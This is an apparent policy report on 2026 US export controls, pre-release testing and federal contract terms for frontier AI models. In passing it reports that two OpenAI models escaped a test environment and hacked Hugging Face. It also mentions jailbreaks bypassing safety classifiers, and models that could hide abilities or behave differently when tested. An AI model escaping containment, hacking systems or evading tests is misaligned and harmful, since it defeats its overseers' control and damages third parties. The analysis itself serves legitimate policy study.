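Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June to negotiate, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that he also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came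 back first. This order makes sense because officials could vet a list of organisations that run critical infrastructure but not the general public.

Commerce withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. At its May run-rate, Anthropic took in about $2.3 billion every 18 days. It kept selling its other models, so it could have lost only part of that revenue. Even so, the controls put far more money at risk than the Pentagon could by cancelling an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years.

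### What each side conceded

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. An attacker who is blocked can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch people who keep trying, and for this purpose it requires customers' Fable data to be kept for 30 days.

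The company also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards) quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a common industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of existing cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the shutdown. Neither side is known to have published a signed agreement.

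The government dropped the licence requirement but still claimed the power to impose one. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is awkward because the administration had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any licensing of AI models.

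Anthropic also kept consulting the government about Mythos 5 after the controls ended, saying on 30 June that it was coordinating with officials on expanding access to more domestic and foreign partners. By July the government had a say in who could use Mythos, which the company had been deciding in April.

### Whether Commerce had the legal power

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent many such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

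The letter cited two provisions. The first is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It fits the danger Lutnick described but not the scope of the order, because it is difficult to see how a risk from Chinese intelligence justifies requiring a licence for a hospital in Canada. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is less tied to particular countries, but the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from members of Congress, asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process for such controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export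 control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters or code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have it.

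Commerce could reply that a chatbot's answers can reveal much more than ordinary software does. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to Claude. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work and compares distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

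Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. The legal objections look strong, but no court is known to have ruled on them, so another developer could receive a similar letter and also have to comply at once or risk prosecution.

### The framework for testing before release

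Executive Order 14409 had meanwhile set up a process meant to make such emergencies less likely. It applies to "covered frontier models", which the order defines only by their ability in cyber operations, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests and a classified threshold, after consulting other security and science officials.

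A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order requires protection for the developer's trade secrets. It also says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

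In return, developers learn early whether officials are worried, help select the first users, and can tell cautious customers that the government has examined the model. Participation should also reduce the risk of a sudden order like the one of 12 June, though Anthropic's experience is discouraging. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the company had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but a different part of the government acted against the model three days after its release.

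The main drawback is delay. The lead among frontier models changed hands so often that autumn that a 30-day wait could use up the whole period in which a model would have ranked first. The delay matters less if the government tests a model while its developer is still testing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that companies may face probing questions about their training data and model design, and that a government store of such details would attract spies.

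The same analysis warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. According to a Hugging Face analysis cited by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment in July, carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, and broke into Hugging Face's AI platform. A review timed to a model's release may also come too late to prevent such an accident during the developer's own tests.

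### The August decisions

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day officials presented it to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

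Officials told the companies that open-weight models were exempt for now. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, and Mitchell's sources added that the administration was considering extending the vetting to open models later. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had access to the people deciding. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary the week before.

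Exempting open-weight models is defensible because the best ones are weaker at hacking than the best closed models, and many come from Chinese companies that would not submit them to the NSA. Testing only the American ones could hold them back without making attackers much weaker. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a developer can add a classifier to a closed model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or switch the model off. If an American open-weight model ever becomes as good at hacking as Mythos, a test before release will be the government's last chance to prevent its spread.

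### Which companies have taken part

No official list of participants has appeared. The clearest case is OpenAI, which said within days of the order that it would give the government early access to covered models. Later in June it showed officials its GPT-5.6 models and, at their request, first released them only to a small group of trusted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the partners as vetted, and *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, says officials had to approve each one. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step". It came before the framework was finished, so it doesn't show how the final process works.

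Anthropic promised early access as part of the June settlement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar agreements dating from 2024, and by May the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. These companies may have just continued under the new framework, which Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected to mirror the existing tests. Attendance at the August meeting is weaker evidence, since Meta and Nvidia could listen to the proposal without accepting it.

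The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and who had seen it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that outsiders cannot see which organisations are shaping the framework or judge whether its tests are any good.

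### Whether a voluntary scheme can stay voluntary

Jessica Tillipman thinks the scheme will become compulsory for companies that want federal business. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. Congress could require agencies to buy only tested models. The president could do much the same through procurement rules. Or individual agencies could start favouring companies that take part, even without a general rule.

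She expects the last of these to happen before the others. An agency that cannot judge a model's hacking ability itself has good reason to trust a central assessment. It might start by scoring tested models higher when it compares bids. Every serious bidder would then get its models tested, and the agency could require testing without losing any of them. Contractors that use a developer's model in federal work would also require the developer to have it tested, so a developer might have to comply even if it had not signed a government contract itself.

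Federal security programmes have followed this path before. FedRAMP, the authorisation process for cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office and became necessary in practice for selling to agencies. Congress later wrote it into law. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information.

Agencies' requirements for AI suppliers so far support only part of her argument. The Department of Energy has turned another Trump order, against "woke AI", into a contract clause that binds subcontractors at every level. Compliance affects whether a supplier can win a contract and be paid. An executive order can therefore become a condition of sale without a new law. But the clause concerns political bias in a model's answers and does not require anyone to submit a model for testing.

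A presidential memorandum of 5 June comes closer to requiring tests. It tells defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. An agency might count a refusal to allow testing as part of such a pattern, but none is known to have done so. In March, the General Services Administration also arranged for CAISI to help evaluate models for its shared AI service, USAi. This makes a government test more useful to sellers but doesn't require them to take one.

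None of these examples makes participation in the new framework a condition of a contract. This does not yet show that Tillipman is wrong, because FedRAMP took years to become a firm requirement and the framework was only a few months old by the autumn. Secrecy may also slow the process she describes. An agency can hardly put a requirement in a public solicitation if most bidders are not allowed to read it, though it could put one in a classified solicitation.

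Her argument is weaker on the size of the customer. A developer that gets so little of its revenue from the government could give up federal sales if the tests became too burdensome. Demands from other contractors would be harder to avoid. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the government, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces. If federal rules led them to insist on tested models, Anthropic could lose much more revenue by refusing the tests.

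The pressure in June came from export law. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the framework amounts to "soft compliance", because a company can't realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown fits that description, although OpenAI had already promised to cooperate. Any developer that declines a test now risks a similar letter, even if it sells nothing to the government. Tillipman may therefore be right that the scheme will not remain voluntary, but procurement may matter less than she expects.

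### Security and predictability

Officials had serious reasons to act quickly on 12 June. Mythos 5 could find flaws that software makers did not know about and write code to exploit them, and Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of safeguards. Three days after its release, a respected company had reported a way past those safeguards. Nobody could yet be sure that the gap was narrow, and a foreign intelligence service needs only a short time to steal data or plant code that stays in a network for years. Anthropic was also judging the safety of a product it was selling. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns had damaged the government's trust.

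Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could get from a Chinese product anything the shutdown denied it. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other researchers could easily check them, which makes a false claim less likely. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

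Later evidence makes an 18-day shutdown look excessive. A short pause while experts examined the report would have been easier to defend. Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous, because it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a bank's security team in London. Since Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, the order also took Mythos 5 away from the American defenders the government wanted to have it.

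Just Security noted that some observers suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about a class of powerful models and not just one company. Still, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order, with a threat of prosecution, after its launch. The public evidence does not show whether this difference reflects the jailbreak report and the timing or the bad relations between Anthropic and the administration.

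Customers complain that they can't plan around a process they can't see. A company whose product ran on Fable 5 on Thursday had to find another model on Friday evening. The Congressional Research Service reports that the shutdown renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American technology, and quotes a warning that such an opaque process doesn't create a "stable, investable, trustworthy industry".

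Smaller developers also object to the government keeping its AI review framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that knows the procedure can schedule its launch around a review, while a start-up that doesn't may spend its money before discovering that it should have asked for one.

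In defending the secrecy, officials cited national security and said the framework was still changing. Keeping the tests secret is sensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities, and an enemy could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. Secrecy about the deadlines, eligibility rules and means of appeal is much harder to justify. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, accepted that the government might classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Tillipman proposes publishing a common method, letting accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, and keeping only the NSA's knowledge of threats in a classified annex.

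Anthropic's position is closer to the government's than its complaints might suggest. On the night of the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. Such a law would also have to settle what developers may share with allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched, but in October Conner could not determine whether the unpublished framework still allows a developer to share a model with a foreign government.

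## The proposed federal contract rule for AI suppliers

The General Services Administration (GSA) drafted its contract terms for AI suppliers in public, whereas the White House kept its testing framework private. GSA posted a first draft in March 2026, published a heavily revised one in the Federal Register on 17 June, and put a third version into effect on 19 October. Contracting officers are already using the terms, but GSA still has to complete the formal rulemaking that would make them a permanent regulation.

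### How a standard clause works

The Pentagon negotiated with AI developers one at a time, so each company could ask for different terms. With a standard clause, GSA writes the terms once and contracting officers put them into every contract of a certain kind. Suppliers on the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of approved vendors, receive the new text as a "mass modification". They have 60 days to accept it, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, and a supplier that refuses can lose its place in the catalogue.

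A company that refused the clause could still sell to the federal government. The clause covers only the schedule and GSA's other government-wide contracts, so the company could use another agency's contract or make a prototype agreement with the Pentagon. GSA also still negotiates prices with each company, and it agreed to Anthropic's 40 per cent discount eight days after the clause took effect.

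Under the March draft, an agency and a supplier could revise the paragraphs on permitted use, data, portability and model changes for a single order, but not those on foreign AI or political neutrality. A developer that wanted to keep a use restriction could have asked each agency for an exception, which the agency could have refused.

### From the March draft to the October clause

*1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns* (Ramish and Colson, 2026) describes the March draft as the first acquisition clause written specifically for AI. GSA released it on 6 March as part of a routine update to schedule contracts and gave suppliers two weeks to comment. According to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and removed the clause from the update after suppliers asked for more time.

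The most contentious term was the licence. The March text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but did not require the supplier to retrain the model or change its weights. Refusals learned in training could therefore remain, but the supplier would probably have had to remove any separate filter that enforced its own policy. For example, an agency's security team could have demanded Claude Fable 5 without the classifiers that block help with hacking.

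The draft appeared a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and its licence resembled the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that some people might trace parts of the draft to the dispute with Anthropic. The neutrality terms came from an executive order of July 2025, so the dispute can't explain the whole draft. The law firm Jones Walker gives a more ordinary reason for the ban on refusals: the government wants what it paid for, whatever commercial or political risks the vendor sees in supplying it.

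GSA dropped the broad licence in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised licence covered only the purposes defined in the contract or order, and only the features the supplier sells commercially. GSA's notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), asked for comments on the new draft by 3 August and left open whether GSA would proceed by rulemaking, by "deviation", or both.

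GSA started with a class deviation, which changes an agency's rules for a whole category of contracts without waiting for rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause at once and decide whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include the clause in a schedule update on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. If GSA kept to that date and allowed the usual 60 days, schedule holders have until early January 2027 to accept the update.

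| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, unless incidental or part of a common product | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control terms remain, with exceptions for open software and fully open models |
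| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles", with diversity programmes as an example of dogma | Principles kept, example removed | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, and only after notice and a chance to fix the fault | At most 25% of the affected order |
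| Duties passed down | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four types of company | Subcontractors that handle government data |

There are no reports that GSA restored the broad licence in October. But the clause still overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it, so a dispute over use restrictions remains possible. Suppose an agency places an order for a model to profile benefit applicants, and the developer's usage policy forbids such profiling. The agency could argue that the policy conflicts with the order. If the June licence still applies, the developer could answer that it sells its model commercially only with that restriction.

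### Data, testing and replacement models

All versions give the government ownership of what its staff enter and most of what the model produces. Suppliers may not train their models on this material. The March draft also barred them from using it for advertising or business decisions and required "eyes off" handling, under which the supplier's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary. That limit protects confidential work but could hinder a developer that relies on human reviewers to catch misuse.

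Records of how the government uses a model can be revealing even if they contain no government documents. If a trade agency's questions about one steel importer tripled in a week, the importer might infer from the number alone that it was under investigation. The October clause therefore protects "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, had proposed a similar test in July. She says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the definition helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and making the product worse.

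To make it easier to change suppliers, the March draft required tools that could export conversations, documents and knowledge bases in open formats, completely enough for another system to rebuild them. The June draft still required data to be exportable. This makes it easier to move files to a new supplier, but does not reduce the other obstacles to switching.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for business buyers, describes the October terms on replacing models. Before withdrawing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside it for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days in the autumn, so a developer might have to keep an old model running longer than it otherwise would. If a change makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must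 also report the change within seven days of identifying it.

Agencies may run their own automated tests on the system their staff use, which is more informative than a public benchmark. Under the March draft, the government could keep its test questions secret. This stops a developer from training a model to pass, but makes a bad result hard to contest. In June, GSA promised to disclose enough for a supplier to understand a finding of non-compliance and fix the problem.

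Suppliers also have to disclose how a system reached its answer, to the extent that the system records this, by summarising its intermediate steps and listing the sources it retrieved. The October text states that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it is still useful to an auditor who wants to know which database a system searched. The June draft exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure.

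### Political neutrality

In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to revise their procurement policies accordingly and to require documentation from suppliers. GSA's March draft turned this guidance into contract terms requiring models to be truthful and nonpartisan and barring suppliers from intentionally building partisan judgments into the models' answers.

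There is a good case for some requirement of this kind. Civil servants must keep their politics out of their work, and taxpayers of every party pay for the chatbots that now help with that work. Without a neutrality term, a few developers' training decisions could affect how agencies describe disputed subjects to millions of people.

It is hard to find a test that both sides would accept. If most economists think a policy has failed, a model's answer that includes this may seem accurate to one official and partisan to another. According to Alston & Bird (2026), speakers at GSA's July listening session complained that the principles had no objective benchmarks or clear evaluation procedures. A reseller would also have had to vouch for another company's training decisions.

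By October GSA had removed most references to the principles. A contractor now has to use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. An auditor can judge those efforts partly by the contractor's methods instead of by a few controversial answers. Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and thought it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. The clause no longer lists the principles, but contractors must still provide documents about them on request.

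The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause does not define. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported testing for bias but feared that officials could call content ideological because they disliked it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though with less opportunity than under the earlier drafts.

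### The comments on the June draft

GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Palantir wanted it to withdraw the rule. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), the company argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the terms were incompatible with commercial practice. Palantir also called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of another company's model.

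Palantir's argument about authority is weak by comparison, because GSA was writing terms for contracts it manages and agencies can buy elsewhere. Palantir's complaint about commercial practice has more support in the administration's policy. GSA (2026) acknowledged in a July memorandum that agencies must minimise regulations that are neither based in law or executive order nor essential to sound procurement. The neutrality terms meet that standard because an executive order requires them, but GSA would have to defend some of the other terms as essential.

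Nvidia concentrated on open-weight models. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The company cited a July letter in which more than 230 companies, including Palantir, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, supported open-weight models. In its own comment, Microsoft raised similar concerns about supplying models that other companies had built. Nvidia described the problem accurately, though it had a commercial interest in the result because it publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them.

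The contractors' associations mostly wanted GSA to fix the rule. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026) welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable and asked for a gradual introduction. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, argued that contractors cannot impose duties on the developers above them in the supply chain. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement added that a contractor cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer from reviewing content. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) warned that small firms would bear a heavier burden.

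Other participants wanted more public control over suppliers. Some speakers at the listening session asked for access to models' full reasoning records, because summaries could give false reassurance. They also wanted suppliers to report incidents that a model started on its own, and warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Civil liberties groups supported protecting government data and wanted stricter oversight in other areas, but like the companies, they opposed the neutrality terms, one of the most disputed parts of the rule.

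### Effects on three kinds of supplier

**A closed-model developer selling directly** could have complied with the June draft more easily than most suppliers. It controls the model, the servers and the product, so it can delete data, give government testers access and keep an old version running. It might have had to follow all four sets of duties, since it would count as developer, operator, integrator and service provider. But a single clause could also have spared it from negotiating data terms with each agency. The October version poses a modest financial risk to it. If the agency in the earlier example bought its $2.5 million a year of ChatGPT in a single order, the developer's liability for removal costs would be capped at about $625,000.

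A platform that resells several models would have been in a much worse position. It would have had to work out which of the four roles each supplier played, persuade each one to accept the matching clause, and answer to the government for models it could not inspect or change. Amazon might get a developer to agree because it brings in so many customers, but a small platform would probably have to drop the model. Agencies would then lose an easy way to compare developers and switch between them.

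The October clause helps by reducing what a reseller has to promise. If another company decides to retire a model, the reseller must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide the successor. The agency's time to prepare then depends on how much notice the developer gives. According to Zava, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice on 30 September that it would retire one of its Sonnet models. A reseller that took the full five business days would have left an agency 54 days to prepare. If a developer gave 14 days' notice, the agency might have only a week, even if the reseller complied with the clause.

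An open-weight publisher could have lost federal users even if it had no federal contract. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that the June duties would reach companies that might not be party to the main contract. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the publisher never sees the government's data, earns nothing from the work and has no reason to sign a federal clause. Without that signature, the contractor could not safely use the model, and the government would have lost a fallback that no developer can withdraw.

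GSA largely solved this in October by defining a subcontractor as a company that handles government data, which a publisher of weights usually does not. The terms on foreign control are still a difficulty. A contractor does not have to pass them on to the publisher of a "fully open" model, one released with its code and training data as well as its weights. This exception does not cover models with public weights but private training data, which include most of the best downloadable models.

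The distinction makes some sense as a security measure. Outsiders are less likely to find behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model if they can't examine the training data, and the best open-weight models come from China. However, GSA also warned in its notice that a foreign owner could secretly change a model during a contract. This risk is greater when the owner runs the model itself, because a downloaded copy stays the same until the user replaces it. American publishers such as Nvidia should find it easier to meet the foreign-control terms, but they may still have to document their ownership for contractors they have never dealt with.

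### Whether uniform terms help the government

Publishing the same terms for everyone has clear advantages over the Pentagon's approach. Companies can see what their competitors have accepted, and the public can read the terms without a lawsuit. Publication also let suppliers object together. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work after refusing an "any lawful use" term on its own, whereas GSA withdrew a similar term for civilian agencies after complaints from across the industry. The civilian dispute had lower stakes than one about weapons, but officials would also have found it hard to punish a whole industry for submitting comments they had requested.

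Uniform wording does less to prevent selective enforcement. GSA can choose the factors it tests for and suspend a model at any time, so officials could treat two companies differently even if their models gave similar answers. The June draft at least tied a suspension to performance issues and ended it once the supplier had dealt with them.

The main argument against the rule is that it might drive away good suppliers, since the leading developers could manage without federal sales. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, said in October that parts of the final clause could still discourage companies from taking part. So far there is little sign that the leading developers are leaving. Wilkinson reported Anthropic's new agreement with GSA after the clause took effect, which suggests that the company found the terms tolerable.

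Fixed compliance costs would burden small suppliers more than large ones. If lawyers, records and testing tools cost $400,000 a year, they would consume 1 per cent of revenue from $40 million of federal sales, but 20 per cent of revenue from $2 million. Small firms were already at a disadvantage before the clause. GSA made its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October 2026, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026), published four days after the clause took effect.

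The October version's terms on data, testing and model changes are reasonable for the government, giving it useful protection at a cost that established suppliers can probably bear. The power to suspend a model without giving a reason is harder to justify. An agency sometimes has to stop using a faulty system immediately, but it could still explain its decision within a few days. In the formal rulemaking, GSA could require that explanation and give the supplier a way to contest the suspension.

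## Whether federal deals and bans changed the companies' positions

By October 2026 the Pentagon was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for the classified work it had once done with Claude. Anthropic had meanwhile overtaken OpenAI in the share of American businesses paying for its models. The ban did not ruin Anthropic, but it is much harder to tell whether the company would have grown faster without the ban, or whether the publicity helped it.

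A federal decision can change a developer's position in five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| What the decision affects | Evidence that would show an effect |
|---|---|
| Direct revenue | Federal sales that one company loses and another gains |
| Contractors and other customers | Military contractors leaving faster than similar firms with no military work |
| Public reputation | A change in the number of users that outlasts the news |
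| Investment and recruitment | Worse funding terms, or fewer accepted job offers, than comparable companies get |
| Rivals' terms | Restrictions that rivals held before the exclusion and gave up because of it |

### Lost federal sales

Anthropic told a court in March that the Pentagon's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Federal sales were far too small to account for that, so most of the possible loss must have been in sales to other customers. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by a market research firm, reached the same conclusion and described contractors avoiding Claude as the main danger.

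A shortage of computing power also reduced the loss. According to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Anthropic was limiting use on every plan in early 2026 because it could not serve all the demand. A company with unmet demand can sell a departing customer's capacity to others, so it loses little while the shortage lasts. In May Ramp expected a new deal with SpaceX to end the shortage for the time being. SpaceX stood to gain from Anthropic's growth elsewhere as well as from the ban, since its subsidiary xAI was taking over part of Anthropic's military work.

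### Contractors and commercial customers

Some customers reacted within days. The Congressional Research Service cites early reports that some defence contractors stopped using Claude while others waited to see how the dispute ended. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told a court in March that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. They included drug companies and financial technology firms, which suggests that the alarm had spread well beyond military suppliers.

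A hundred requests would barely change a count of customers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks how many of its business customers pay each AI company. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that about 4 per cent of Anthropic's customers cancelled in an ordinary month. Ramp's data covered more than 70,000 organisations by the summer. If it covered as many in March, about 21,000 of them were paying Anthropic, and more than 800 would have cancelled that month anyway.

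The size of the customers matters more than their number. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, estimates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Losing a few of these large customers could cost more than losing a thousand small firms. Mongan's figure does not show how large the hundred customers were or how many left.

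Microsoft, which sells the government OpenAI's models as well as its own software, sided with Anthropic in court. It asked for a temporary restraining order, arguing that technology companies would otherwise have to alter their products and contracts "immediately". Excluding a supplier can therefore impose costs on a contractor even if it has other models to sell.

Military contractors still had reason to avoid Anthropic in the autumn. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported in September that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said both the department and the defence industry still treated Anthropic as a risk. The California court had struck down one supply chain risk designation the week before, but the other remained in force.

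About seven months after the ban, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events", according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. A company that knew it had already suffered very large losses would take a legal risk by calling them only possible, so the wording suggests that the losses had been modest compared with total revenue. Anthropic may also have lost sales without knowing it.

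A better test would compare military contractors with similar companies without military work. Ramp's published figures don't allow this comparison, because they divide businesses by size, industry and AI supplier but not by military contracts.

### App users and reputation

Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February, the day after the ban, up from 124th a month earlier. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the app research firm Sensor Tower, reports that Claude's US downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday, doubling in two days. On 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

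Many people also uninstalled ChatGPT. Uninstalls in the United States almost quadrupled from the Friday to the Saturday, and over the next few days they averaged about three times the previous month's level. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold in a day.

The timing leaves little doubt that the Pentagon dispute caused most of this surge, but two federal decisions came within hours of each other. Some users admired Anthropic's refusal, while others objected to OpenAI's new agreement. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) adds that some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting President Trump. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) linked the boycott to OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract. That contract was already eight months old, so users seem to have objected more to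 OpenAI stepping in just after a competitor had refused than to its working with the military.

The percentages make the change look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 per cent. ChatGPT had only 2 per cent fewer daily US users that weekend than a week earlier. App store rankings reflect recent downloads and don't show how many people keep using an app.

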